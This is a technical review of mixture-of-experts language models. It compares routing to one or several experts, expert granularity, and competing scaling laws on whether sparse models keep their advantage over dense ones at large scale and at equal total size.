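Fedus and colleagues compared Switch-Base with a top-2 model that was otherwise the same. Both had 128 experts in each routed layer and trained on 32 TPU cores. The top-2 model's experts were as large as Switch's, so it did more computation per token. Switch-Base+ is Switch-Base widened until it ran about as slowly as the top-2 model. The last column shows the time to reach a loss of about 1.50.

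| Model | Experts per token | Capacity factor | Loss after 100,000 steps | Examples per second | Hours to target loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-2 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.547 | 840 | 68.7 |
| Switch-Base | 1 | 2.0 | 1.554 | 860 | 72.8 |
| Top-2 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.559 | 790 | 80.7 |
| Switch-Base | 1 | 1.25 | 1.553 | 910 | 65.0 |
| Top-2 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.572 | 860 | 80.1 |
| Switch-Base | 1 | 1.0 | 1.561 | 1,000 | 62.8 |
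| Switch-Base+ | 1 | 1.0 | 1.534 | 780 | 67.6 |

With a capacity factor of 2.0, the top-2 model had a slightly lower loss than Switch and reached the target sooner. Switch was better on both measures at the two lower capacity factors, and at 1.0 it reached the target in 62.8 hours, the shortest time of all.

Lower capacity factors put the top-2 model at a disadvantage because a token that uses two experts needs two slots. If the capacity formula applies unchanged to top-2 layers, a factor of 2.0 provides just enough slots for an even split, and the layer would have to drop at least half of all token assignments at 1.0 and at least 37% at 1.25. Only the comparison at 2.0 lets most tokens use two experts. Switch leaves about half its slots empty at that setting, which may be why the two models ran at almost the same speed.

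The case for one expert was therefore mainly about speed. The best top-2 run needed about 208 million examples to reach the target (hours multiplied by examples per second), 8% fewer than the fastest Switch run, but processed them 16% more slowly. Software may explain part of the difference in speed, since the top-2 model slowed down when Fedus and colleagues cut its capacity factor from 2.0 to 1.25, even though that change reduces the work.

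Switch-Base+ is better evidence for using one expert per token. It had the lowest loss of any model in the table and reached the target about an hour before the best top-2 run, so making the model wider was a slightly better use of the extra time than sending each token to a second expert.

### Later tests of a second expert

Zoph and colleagues repeated the comparison a year later, using models with 32 experts per layer that do as much computation per token as T5-Large, each trained on 100 billion tokens. In all three pairs of models they trained with the same capacity factor, top-2 routing had a lower loss than top-1, by 0.002 to 0.006 nats. At a training capacity factor of 1.25, for example, the loss was 1.369 with top-2 and 1.373 with top-1. This advantage is small compared with the 0.090 reduction from tripling the size of a dense model.

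Zoph and colleagues revised the earlier recommendation to two experts with a capacity factor of 1.25. *Slicing and Dicing* attributes the change to better load balancing, but they attributed it to scale. By their account, the Switch comparison used about an eighth as much compute, and the router took up a larger share of the work in its smaller models, which made a second expert look less worthwhile. The fixed capacity factor probably also matters, because at 1.25 a top-2 layer can run at most 1.25 experts per token on average, so the second choices mainly fill slots that would otherwise hold padding. Raising the capacity factor to 2.0 lowered the loss by another 0.009 but made each training step of their largest model 14% slower.

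Clark and colleagues still recommended one expert. They tested one, two and four experts per token in models of several sizes. More experts always lowered the loss for a given number of training steps, but each full-size expert added compute. For a given amount of compute, models with one expert were always among the best, and halving the number of experts per token nearly doubled the speed of training and inference. Given a model's FLOPs and total parameters, the number of experts per token made little difference to the loss they predicted.

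These results agree more than the recommendations do. Using a second full-size expert per token helps a little, but using the same compute another way can usually help as much. None of these tests covers the case where experts get smaller as the number used per token grows.

### Splitting experts instead of adding them

A layer can use more experts with the same compute if each expert is smaller. Granularity is the number of times smaller an expert is than the dense feed-forward network it replaces. Raising it from 1 to G means splitting every expert into G smaller ones and sending each token to G of them. The table shows the layer from the first section, with eight full-size experts and token vectors of 512 numbers, split at different granularities. Every version stores 16.8 million expert weights and uses 2.1 million per token.

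| Granularity | Experts | Used per token | Weights per expert | Router weights | Possible combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 2.10 million | 4,096 | 8 |
| 2 | 16 | 2 | 1.05 million | 8,192 | 120 |
| 4 | 32 | 4 | 0.52 million | 16,384 | 35,960 |
| 8 | 64 | 8 | 0.26 million | 32,768 | 4.4 billion |

The router grows with the number of experts but stays small here, under 2% of the active expert weights even with 64 experts. The number of possible expert combinations grows much faster, because a token can use any four of 32 experts instead of one of eight.

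DeepSeek applied the idea in DeepSeekMoE (Dai and colleagues, 2024), which splits the experts into smaller ones and adds shared experts. The shared experts process every token and are meant to hold knowledge that all tokens need. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model activates 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters and performs about as well as a dense model with 7 billion. That comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting, because DeepSeekMoE also stores more than twice as many parameters as the dense model.

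Li and colleagues isolated the effect of the number of experts per token in models with up to 300 million active parameters. They kept the active expert parameters fixed, so a layer with half-size experts used two per token and a layer with full-size experts used one. With the number of experts in the layer held constant, the loss generally fell as the experts grew, because the model stored more parameters, but it rose between half-size and full-size experts. A layer with 64 full-size experts stores twice as many expert weights as one with 64 half-size experts, so the harm from using a single expert per token outweighed the benefit of storing more weights.

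Their tentative explanation is that each token then updates only one row of the router's weights, which is not true of a router like Switch's. For such a router, a more likely reason is that there is no direct evidence about any second expert, as in the example above. The layer may also have too few combinations to choose from.

Splitting a feed-forward network into pieces does not help by itself. Li and colleagues also divided an ordinary network into two, four or eight pieces and ran all of them for every token, and the loss got worse at every model size they tried. Any benefit must therefore come from choosing among the pieces, or from the larger total number of parameters that choosing allows for the same amount of computation.

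### Why more combinations might help

Boix-Adsera and Rigollet (2025), in *The power of fine-grained experts*, use a model that answers questions on three subjects in three languages to illustrate the value of combining experts. If each token uses one expert, the model needs nine experts, one for every pairing of subject and language. If each token uses two, it needs only six, because the French expert can work with the mathematics expert on one question and the biology expert on the next.

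They turned this intuition into a theorem. In the simplest case, every expert ignores its input and always outputs the same vector. A layer that uses one of eight experts can then produce only eight different outputs, while one that uses four of 32 can add up four vectors in 35,960 ways. The theorem compares a layer that uses k of m experts with another that uses k′ of m′ and has the same number of active parameters. Write C(m, k) for the number of ways to choose k experts from m. If

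C(m′, k′) < c·C(m, k)^0.99

for a certain small constant c, the first layer can compute a function that the second cannot approximate well, however its weights are set. The average squared error is always at least a fixed fraction of the function's own average squared size.

The proof shows that random router weights divide the possible inputs into regions, one per combination of experts, and that many of these regions contain a fair share of the inputs. It then uses experts whose sums differ clearly from region to region. A layer with far fewer combinations has to use the same experts for inputs that need different outputs. With more work, the same argument covers linear experts and experts that use the original transformer's max(0, x) function.

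DeepSeek-V3 uses 8 of 256 experts per token, which gives about 4 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations. By the theorem, a layer that used one expert per token would need roughly that many experts to imitate every function a DeepSeek-V3 layer can compute. The researchers call this estimate heuristic because they did not calculate c.

The theorem is about what a layer can represent, and it guarantees only that some hard function exists. Language may not need such functions, and training may not find them. Clark and colleagues ran a small test with a router that chose experts by a fixed rule based on the token's identity, so two tokens that shared an expert in one layer shared one in every layer. Changing the rule from layer to layer gave tokens many more possible routes through the model but did not change its performance. The test varied combinations across layers and used a router that could not learn,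 so it does not contradict the theorem, but it shows that more combinations are not always useful.

Boix-Adsera and Rigollet also listed the choices in well-known models as of May 2025:

| Model | Experts used per token | Possible combinations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 of 256 | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 64 | 635,376 |
| DBRX | 4 of 16 | 1,820 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 8 | 28 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 of 128 | 128 |

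Meta's Llama 4 models still used one expert per token, four years after Switch.

### How small should the experts be?

In the theorem, finer experts are always at least as good, and an early scaling law by Krajewski and colleagues led to the same conclusion. Three later studies found that experts can become too small, but they disagree about the best size.

Tian and colleagues at Ant Group split 64 experts into as many as 512 while keeping the total and active parameters fixed, so the number used per token rose from 2 to 16. The loss fell until about 12 experts per token and then rose. This optimum stayed about the same from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ training FLOPs. They also call it a granularity of 12, measuring experts against a feed-forward network twice as wide as the token's vector. Measured against the usual network, which is four times as wide as the vector, the granularity would be 24.

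Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, trained models at Tencent with 1 to 20 active experts, a count that includes shared ones. Their scaling law contains the term

e·G + f/G

where G is the number of active experts and e and f are fitted constants. The second part shrinks as G grows and the first part grows, so the term is smallest at G = √(f/e), which comes to 6.78. They note that this is close to the eight or nine active experts of DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B.

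The table shows how much the number of experts matters in each formula. Tian's column gives the compute a dense model would need to reach the same loss, divided by the sparse model's compute. The sparse model activates 3.1% of its experts and trains with 10²² FLOPs. The calculation uses base-2 logarithms of granularity, which reproduce the published optimum and sevenfold advantage. Zhao's column gives the size of the term above relative to its minimum.

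| Active experts per token | Tian: compute advantage over dense (higher is better) | Zhao: relative penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 (extrapolated) | 3.46 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 1.84 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 1.14 |
| 8 | 7.2 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 7.2 | 1.17 |
| 16 | 7.2 | 1.39 |

Under both formulas, one expert is a poor choice and anything from about 4 to 12 is close to the best. Tian's formula is almost flat between 8 and 16, so the exact optimum of 12 matters little. Zhao's penalty is only one part of the loss, so a value of 1.14 does not mean the loss is 14% higher.

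Li and colleagues found that the best expert size depends on the model. The best models used two to four experts per token with 50 million active parameters, four to eight with 110 million, and eight or more with 300 million. For a given number of active parameters, adding more total parameters moved the optimum slightly toward larger experts. They generally recommend a granularity of about 4, which is much coarser than Tian's, although the optimum shifted toward finer experts in their largest models.

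Li and colleagues suggest that Tian and colleagues arrived at finer experts because they tied the size of the experts to their number, while Li's study varied the two separately. This explanation is unconvincing because, at a fixed total and active size, smaller experts always mean more of them, and Li's own optimum comes from that tradeoff. Li and colleagues also suspect that Zhao's fixed optimum comes from fitting a formula with many free constants to a limited range of models. The form of Zhao's law supports part of this criticism. It multiplies the term e·G + f/G by a factor that depends on model size, which can change how much G matters but not which G is best. Zhao and colleagues chose this form because separate fits suggested it, but it rules out an optimum that shifts with size.

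Other differences between the studies may matter more:

- Shared experts. Tian's and Zhao's models usually had at least one, and both teams found that a small share of them helped. Li's main models had none, and adding one gave equal or worse results.
- Balance. Tian and colleagues found that poor load balancing moves the optimum toward larger experts. Li's main runs allowed the layer to drop tokens.
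- Training length. Tian's models trained on over three times the compute-optimal number of tokens, and Li's on about 20 per active parameter. Zhao's fit, however, gives the same optimum for any amount of data.

No study has varied all of these together. Tian and colleagues trained a larger model, with 17.5 billion parameters and 12 routed experts per token, that matched a dense model with seven times as many active parameters. They used only one granularity, so the result confirms the overall advantage over a dense model but not the choice of 12 experts.

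All three optima are based on loss at a given compute or model size. They leave out communication, which grows with the number of experts per token. With eight experts per token, Switch-Base would send up to about 12 KB per token in each direction for every routed layer, instead of 1.5 KB. The Amazon cluster search did include communication, and its best design used only two of its 96 experts per token.

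## Do the gains disappear in very large models?

Clark and colleagues found that the advantage of sparse models over dense ones shrinks as models grow. They estimated the size at which experts would stop helping by extrapolating from models with at most 1.3 billion active parameters. Two later groups attributed this result to training every model on the same amount of text, and argued that with enough text the advantage grows with model size.

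### A smaller benefit for larger models

Clark and colleagues trained all 168 models on 130 billion tokens and compared three ways of choosing experts. Sinkhorn-BASE (S-BASE) uses learned scores, as Switch does, but adjusts them so that every expert receives nearly the same number of tokens. RL-R uses reinforcement learning and is rewarded according to the probability the model gives to the correct token. HASH assigns experts by a fixed rule that depends only on the token's identity.

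They started with a formula in which model size and experts contribute separately:

log L = a log N + b log E + d

L is the loss, N the number of active parameters and E the number of experts per routed layer, and the logarithms are base 10. Under this formula, doubling the experts cuts the loss by the same percentage in small and large models. It missed some measured losses by more than 0.2 nats, mostly by making large models with many experts look too good. They therefore added a term that lets size and experts interact:

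log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d

At a fixed size N, the slope of log L against log E is now b + c log N, so doubling the number of experts multiplies the loss by 2^(b + c log N). For S-BASE, b is −0.088 and c is 0.007. Doubling the experts therefore cuts the loss by 2.6% at 15 million active parameters, where the slope is −0.038, and by 1.7% at 1.3 billion, where the slope is −0.024.

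The final version replaces E with the effective expert count Ê, which levels off. The refitted constants are b = −0.108 and c = 0.009. Doubling Ê cuts the loss by 3.0% at 15 million active parameters and 1.8% at 1.3 billion. Doubling the actual number of experts reduces the loss less once a layer has many. Going from 128 to 256 experts lowers the loss of the model with 1.3 billion active parameters by only 1.1%.

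### The predicted cut-off

Since c is positive, the slope moves toward zero as N grows. It reaches zero when

N = 10^(−b/c)

For S-BASE this gives 10^(0.108/0.009) = 10¹², or 1 trillion active parameters. Clark and colleagues reported 937 billion, presumably because they used unrounded constants, along with 85 billion for RL-R and 83 billion for HASH. Above the cut-off, the formula predicts that adding experts raises the loss.

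Because Ê saturates, no sparse model can match a dense model larger than the cut-off. If Ê could grow without limit, a sparse model below the cut-off could, with enough experts, match a dense model of any size.

The calculation is very sensitive to small errors. The value c = 0.009 is rounded and could be anything from 0.0085 to 0.0095, and across that range the S-BASE cut-off falls from 5.1 trillion to 230 billion. The constants from the version without saturation give a cut-off of 3.7 trillion. Clark and colleagues warned that an error in the second decimal place of b shifts the cut-off by orders of magnitude.

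The estimated cut-off also depends on the test text. The version without saturation was also fitted to five other text collections. For S-BASE, these fits put the cut-off at about 13 billion active parameters on Curation Corpus, a set of news articles with summaries, and at over 600 trillion on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles.

A more useful result of the formula is the effective parameter count, the size of the dense model that would have the same loss. For S-BASE with 64 experts per routed layer, the published constants give roughly

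effective parameters = 97 × N^0.834

The exponent is below 1, so the effective size grows more slowly than the active size.

| Active parameters | Dense model with equal loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 94 million | 6.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.9 billion | 3.0 |
| 10 billion | 21 billion | 2.1 |
| 37 billion | 64 billion | 1.7 |
| 100 billion | 146 billion | 1.5 |
| 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 1.0 |

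Only the first two rows lie within the range of the experiments. The 937-billion cut-off is about 700 times larger than the largest model in the fit.

Clark and colleagues tested one model beyond that range, an RL-R model with 64 experts and more than 7 billion active parameters. They calculated that a change of only 0.01 in b would have moved the RL-R cut-off to 9 billion, in which case the new model should have had almost no advantage. But it clearly beat a dense model of the same active size after 100 billion tokens. The training settings differed from those of the main study, so the run can't confirm the fitted constants, but it makes a cut-off just above 7 billion unlikely.

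They were fairly optimistic and expected the best router to remain useful beyond 900 billion active parameters, although the ratio in the table falls well before that.

### A similar pattern at Meta

Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts*, had already found that the gap between sparse and dense models narrowed with scale. They trained dense models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters and sparse models with 15 billion to 1.1 trillion, all on 300 billion tokens. The sparse models sent each token to two of 512 experts in every other layer.

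The table pairs models of the same width and depth. Accuracy is the average on six language tasks without any examples or fine-tuning. The last column shows how much more training compute a dense model would need for the same accuracy, estimated with the paper's method of interpolating between dense models.

| Dense model | Sparse model | Dense accuracy | Sparse accuracy | Compute a dense model needs |
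|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 15 billion | 53.6 | 62.4 | 3.6× |
| 355 million | 52 billion | 60.4 | 68.2 | 3.9× |
| 1.3 billion | 207 billion | 66.8 | 70.7 | 2.3× |
| 6.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 72.2 | 75.0 | over 1.4× |

The sparse models' lead in accuracy shrinks from 8.8 points to 2.8. The last estimate is a lower bound, because the largest sparse model beat the 13-billion-parameter dense model, which used 1.47 times as much compute. Each sparse model also used 19% to 30% more FLOPs than its dense partner, so the accuracy comparison slightly favors the sparse models.

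The advantage also depended on the test text. On text like the training data, the sparse models matched dense models that used 8 to 16 times as much compute. On the Pile, a collection of 22 varied text sources, the dense models they matched used about 4 times as much compute at small sizes and about twice as much at the largest. Artetxe and colleagues tested only one sparse configuration and used the same training settings for sparse and dense models, so a better-tuned sparse model might have kept more of its advantage.

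### What a fixed amount of text does to the comparison

Both studies trained every model on the same amount of text. According to the refitted Chinchilla formula, this alone would make the advantage shrink as models grow. The formula has one loss term that depends on model size and another that depends on the amount of training text. With 130 billion tokens, the size term for a dense model is 1.54 nats at 15 million parameters, 0.33 at 1.3 billion and 0.03 at 937 billion, while the data term stays at 0.18. If experts act like extra parameters, they can reduce only the size term, which is almost zero in the largest model.

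The result changes if the training text grows with the model. At 20 tokens per parameter, the size term makes up about half of the reducible loss at both 1.3 billion and 937 billion parameters, so there is still loss for experts to reduce. This argument uses a formula for dense models, but it suggests that a shrinking advantage at a fixed number of tokens is weak evidence about models trained on much more text.

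Clark and colleagues found some direct support for this. They trained their smallest HASH models for up to 1 million steps, or about 520 billion tokens. Four times as much text lowered the loss by 0.05 nats without routing and by 0.07 with 512 experts. They therefore expected the cut-off to rise with more training tokens, and cautioned that their numbers applied only to training on 130 billion tokens.

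### A scaling law with variable training length

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, made the objection explicit. They argued that the pessimistic conclusions rested on a fixed training length and on experts as large as the feed-forward network they replace. They ran over 100 experiments with models of 129 million to 3.7 billion parameters, 16 billion to 130 billion training tokens and granularities of 1 to 16. The expansion rate in the main experiments was always 64. They fitted the formula

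L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

G is the granularity and D is the number of training tokens. N here means total parameters outside the embedding table, whereas in Clark's formula it means active parameters. A model with an expansion rate of 64 stores 43 times as many parameters as it uses per token, rather than 64 times, because expansion does not multiply the attention weights. The largest model, with 3.7 billion parameters, therefore had only 85 million active ones.

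The constants differ between sparse and dense models:

| Constant | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| a | 18.1 | 16.3 |
| α | 0.115 | 0.126 |
| b | 30.8 | 26.7 |
| β | 0.147 | 0.127 |
| g | 2.1 | – |
| γ | 0.58 | – |
| c | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Krajewski and colleagues then searched for the best combination of model size, training tokens and granularity for each compute budget, counting the router's FLOPs. They predicted that a sparse model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs would match a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute. The table shows the calculation behind that claim, using a granularity of 16 for the sparse model.

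| Model | Training FLOPs | Active parameters | Training tokens | Size term (nats) | Data term (nats) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 10²⁰ | 0.61 billion | 27 billion | 1.273 | 1.263 | 3.006 |
| Sparse | 10²⁰ | 0.70 billion | 21 billion | 1.155 | 0.935 | 2.560 |
| Dense | 2 × 10²¹ | 2.8 billion | 121 billion | 1.053 | 1.045 | 2.569 |

The sparse model matches a dense model with 20 times the compute. At equal compute, most of its advantage comes from the data term, where it is ahead by 0.33 nats, compared with 0.12 for the size term. In this fit, sparse models learn more from each token, which extra storage alone would not explain. The separate fits may also have assigned some of the benefit of size to the data term.

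The predicted saving rises above 40 times for budgets beyond 10²⁵ FLOPs, but this is an extrapolation to about 500,000 times the compute of the largest experiment, which used about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The published constants give a saving of only about 30 times around 10²⁵ FLOPs. Rounding can explain the difference, because the prediction is very sensitive to small changes in the exponents.

Krajewski and colleagues explained the conflict with Clark's study by training length. If it stays fixed while models grow, both sparse and dense models end up badly undertrained, and at that point dense models do better. But by their own formula, a sparse model trained on 130 billion tokens would stay ahead at every size. Its data term is 0.32 nats lower than the dense model's, whatever the model size. Its size term becomes slightly larger than that of a dense model with equal active parameters at around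 1 trillion active parameters, but the difference never exceeds 0.02 nats.

The formula adds a size term and a data term, so it cannot represent large sparse models losing more performance than dense ones when training text is limited. The two studies also differ in their routers and training data. Krajewski and colleagues used a method in which each expert picks the tokens it scores highest, which guarantees a balanced load. Training length is a plausible reason for the disagreement, but their experiments do not isolate its effect.

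### How much compute would a dense model need?

Tian and colleagues at Ant Group approached the question more directly in their study of expert size. They measured efficiency leverage, which is how many times more training compute a dense model needs than a sparse one to reach the same loss. They trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion total parameters and tuned the learning rate and batch size to each compute budget.

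They also let the amount of text vary with the compute budget. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, their fits give an optimal dense model with about 2.3 billion parameters trained on 22 billion tokens, and an optimal sparse model with 1.5 billion active parameters trained on 34 billion tokens. If sparse models need more text per active parameter, a fixed amount of text puts them at a disadvantage, which is how Tian and colleagues explained Clark's result. The formula from Krajewski and colleagues does not support this explanation, since its optimal sparse model trains on slightly fewer tokens than the dense one.

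In the paper's experiments, efficiency leverage grew with compute at every activation rate tested. The table applies the fitted law to models that activate 3.1% of their experts and have a granularity of 12, as the paper defines it. The FLOP counts include only the forward pass.

| Training FLOPs | Efficiency leverage |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 2.9 |
| 10²⁰ | 4.6 |
| 10²² | 7.2 |
| 10²⁴ | 11.5 |

Each tenfold increase in compute raises the leverage by about 26%. The experiments behind the law went up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, so the last two rows are extrapolations.

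To test the law, Tian and colleagues trained Ling-mini-beta, a pilot model with 0.85 billion active and 17.5 billion total parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same 1 trillion tokens. The dense model learned faster at first, but by the end of training the losses were within about 0.01 nats of each other. Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 on a broad set of benchmarks, compared with 44.0 for the dense model, and used about a seventh as much compute.

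The pair tests the extrapolation because the pilot used about six times as much compute as the largest runs used to fit the law. However, the dense model was an inefficient baseline. It trained on 1 trillion tokens, or 164 per parameter, far more than the roughly 20 that make the best use of compute. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, a dense model with 14.5 billion parameters and 290 billion tokens would reach the same loss with about 30% less compute. Against that baseline, the sevenfold saving would be about fivefold, though a different balance of size and text might help the sparse model too.

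These estimates also leave out how fast real machines run each design, a criticism that *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* makes of the scaling laws from all three groups. The best design in its cluster search ran at 12.4% of peak speed. If a dense model ran at 40% on the same machines, a tenfold reduction in FLOPs would become a threefold reduction in machine time.

### Small experts beyond 50 billion parameters

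In *Scaling Fine-Grained MoE Beyond 50B Parameters*, Krajewski, Chochowski and Korzekwa (2025) ran a larger test of the claim that small experts improve scaling. At NVIDIA, they trained models with 11 billion and 56 billion total parameters, comparing layers of eight full-size experts with layers of 64 experts that were each an eighth of the size. They trained the smaller models on 50 billion tokens and the larger ones on 300 billion.

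| Experts used per token | Active parameters (11B / 56B model) | Loss, 11B model | Loss, 56B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8, as in Switch | 2.7B / 10.7B | 2.233 | 1.811 |
| 8 of 64 | 2.7B / 10.7B | 2.183 | 1.779 |
| 2 of 8 | 3.9B / 17.1B | 2.168 | 1.780 |
| 16 of 64 | 3.9B / 17.1B | 2.166 | 1.757 |

In the 56-billion model, eight small experts matched two full-size ones while using 37% fewer active parameters. Average accuracy on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.3 with one full-size expert to 59.0 with eight small ones. The benefit of small experts also grew with longer training. In the 11-billion model, eight small experts reached the Switch-like model's final loss in 22% fewer steps when training lasted 25 billion tokens, and in 34% fewer when it lasted 100 billion.

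These results can be used to check the 2024 scaling law. Krajewski and colleagues had fitted a second set of constants for an expansion rate of 16, which is closer to the rate of 8 used here. With those constants, the law predicts that splitting each expert into eight would lower the loss by 0.058 nats in the 11-billion model and 0.048 in the 56-billion one. The measured gains were 0.050 and 0.032, so the prediction was reasonably accurate for the smaller model but 50% too high for the larger one.

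The NVIDIA experiments included no dense models, so they cannot show whether the advantage of sparse models over dense ones grows or shrinks. They do show that as training gets longer, the Switch design, which sends each token to a single full-size expert, becomes less representative of what sparse models can do. Clark's comparison used only full-size experts, so it may understate what sparse models can do at scale.

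### Constants or exponents?

The disagreement is about how the gap between the loss curves of dense and sparse models changes as compute grows. If experts change only the constant in a power law, a sparse model saves about the same factor of compute at every scale. If they change the exponent, the saving keeps growing or shrinking for as long as the law holds. Clark and colleagues measured a weaker exponent for sparse models, which implies that the saving shrinks. Doubling the active parameters cut the loss by 5.3% in their dense models and by 4.1% in models with 512 experts. In the fits from Krajewski and colleagues and Tian and colleagues, the saving grows instead.

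Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, derived a theoretical bound that falls between these positions. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the expected squared error of a trained sparse model is at most

N^(−2β/d) + N/n + T·ℓ·k·log(eM/k)/n

N is the number of active parameters, n the number of training examples, T the number of layers, ℓ the length of the text, and k the number of experts used per token out of M. The exponents depend on β, the smoothness of the function to be learned, and d, the number of dimensions needed to describe the data. The first term is the error from the network's limited capacity, and the second is the error from limited data. Both have the same exponents as in dense networks, with active parameters in place of total parameters.

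The number of experts appears only in the logarithm in the last term, which accounts for learning which experts to use. With one expert per token, going from 64 to 1,024 experts raises that term by about half. This worst-case analysis therefore guarantees the same exponents for sparse and dense models.

A worst-case bound limits how badly a model can do, but real models may do much better. In small experiments by Zoubeirou a Mayaki with four experts per token, increasing the layer from 16 to 64 experts raised the routing term by 58%, yet the validation loss fell from 2.73 to 2.37. This is probably because experts specialize, which the bound does not account for. The theory gives no reason to expect the advantage of experts to vanish at scale, but it does not rule that out either, because two models with the same upper bound can have quite different errors.

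### What released models can show

Developers have since built sparse models much larger than those in these experiments. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and Meta moved from the dense Llama-405B to sparse designs in Llama 4. These choices suggest that companies with large training budgets expect sparse models to be worth the trouble, probably based on unpublished internal tests. The resulting models also show that sparse models with tens of billions of active parameters can train successfully.

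The adoption of sparse models does not measure their advantage over dense ones, because nobody has published a comparable dense model trained on the same text and with the same methods as DeepSeek-V3. Developers also consider serving costs and their existing hardware and software. A successful sparse model may owe much of its quality to its training data. DeepSeek-V3 also lies below all three cut-offs that Clark and colleagues reported, so it does not contradict them.

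The competing laws make very different predictions for such a twin. For a model with 37 billion active parameters and 64 experts per layer, Clark's formula gives an equivalent dense model of 64 billion parameters, 1.7 times as large. Tian and colleagues' law gives a ratio of about 11 at 10²⁴ FLOPs, which would mean a dense model with more than 400 billion parameters. Krajewski and colleagues' constants imply a saving of around 30 times at a similar FLOP count. The three figures assume different designs and amounts of text, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole range.

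The largest FLOP-matched pair among the studies so far, Switch-XXL and T5-XXL, is much smaller, at roughly 11 billion parameters per token.

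## Does a sparse model still win at equal total size, memory and data?

In most of the comparisons so far, the sparse model stores many more parameters than the dense one. A developer with limited memory may instead have to choose between models of the same total size, such as a dense model that uses all of its 7 billion parameters for every token and a sparse model that uses only some of its 7 billion. The dense model is usually expected to win, because the sparse model leaves most of its parameters idle on each token.

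Three groups tested this expectation in 2025. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, fitted one formula to dense and sparse models and used it to find the best design for a given amount of memory. Li and colleagues at the AI company StepFun and Fudan University, a different group from the one behind *Slicing and Dicing*, compared dense and sparse models with the same total parameters, compute and text. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, looked for the best share of idle experts at a fixed total size. The winner depends on what the comparison holds equal:

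| Held equal | What differs | Usual winner | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per token, training text | Sparse model stores more | Sparse | Fedus and colleagues |
| Training compute | Sparse model stores more and often reads more text | Sparse | Tian and colleagues |
| Total parameters, training text | Dense model uses more compute | Dense | Li and colleagues |
| Total parameters, training compute | Sparse model reads more text | Sparse, within a range of activation rates | Li and colleagues, Ludziejewski and colleagues |
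| Total parameters, training compute, unique text | Sparse model rereads its text | Sparse on loss, unclear on tasks | Li and colleagues |
| Memory in use, training compute | Sparse model reads more text | Sparse, unless memory is small and the budget large | Ludziejewski and colleagues |

The third row supports the usual expectation. Li and colleagues measured loss in bits per character, the average number of bits a model needs to encode one character of new text, so lower is better. At about four characters per token, a difference of 0.01 is about 0.03 nats per token. After 130 billion training tokens, a dense model with 6.5 billion parameters scored 0.4594, and a sparse model of the same total size with a 20% activation rate scored 0.4703. However, the dense model had used 4.7 times as much compute. In the other equal-size comparisons, the sparse model used the compute it saved to train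 on more text.

### Cheaper tokens buy more text

Ludziejewski and colleagues trained over 280 models with up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters, on up to 80 billion tokens. Their sparse models follow the Switch design, which sends each token to one full-size expert. They tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and found that models with more experts need a lower one. For the same number of active parameters, their formula sets the rate for a model with 32 experts at about 42% of the dense model's. Using the same rate for both would therefore put one at a disadvantage.

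Their scaling law is

L = a·Ê^δ·N^(α + γ ln Ê) + b·Ê^ω·D^(β + ζ ln Ê) + c

N is the number of active parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and Ê is Clark and colleagues' adjusted expert count, which levels off as experts are added. For any fixed number of experts, the law reduces to the Chinchilla formula with constants specific to that number. In a dense model, the size term shrinks as N^0.182 and the data term as D^0.197. With 32 experts, the exponents are 0.156 for size and 0.265 for data. Experts therefore reduce the benefit of extra active parameters, as Clark's team found, and increase the benefit of extra text, as Krajewski's team argued.

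For a given compute budget, the best sparse model uses fewer parameters per token than the best dense model and trains on more tokens. With 10²¹ FLOPs, under the law, the best dense model has 5.7 billion parameters and trains on 29.3 billion tokens, about 5 per parameter. The best model with 32 experts has 2.85 billion active parameters and trains on 58.4 billion tokens, about 20 per active parameter. Zoubeirou a Mayaki rechecked these optima and found that tokens per active parameter rose with every increase in the number of experts, at every budget.

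The same tradeoff holds when total size is fixed. The table applies the published constants to three models with about 1.1 billion total parameters, each trained with 7.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

| Experts per layer | Active parameters | Training tokens | Size term (nats) | Data term (nats) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 1.10 billion | 12.0 billion | 0.691 | 0.565 | 2.619 |
| 2 | 0.71 billion | 18.7 billion | 0.739 | 0.506 | 2.608 |
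| 4 | 0.43 billion | 31.0 billion | 0.797 | 0.440 | 2.601 |

The sparse models lose on the size term but gain more on the data term. Ludziejewski and colleagues trained models of these three designs, and the sparse ones reached a lower loss over a range of compute budgets. The predicted gains of 0.011 and 0.018 nats are small, but larger than the law's typical error of about 0.004 on runs left out of the fit.

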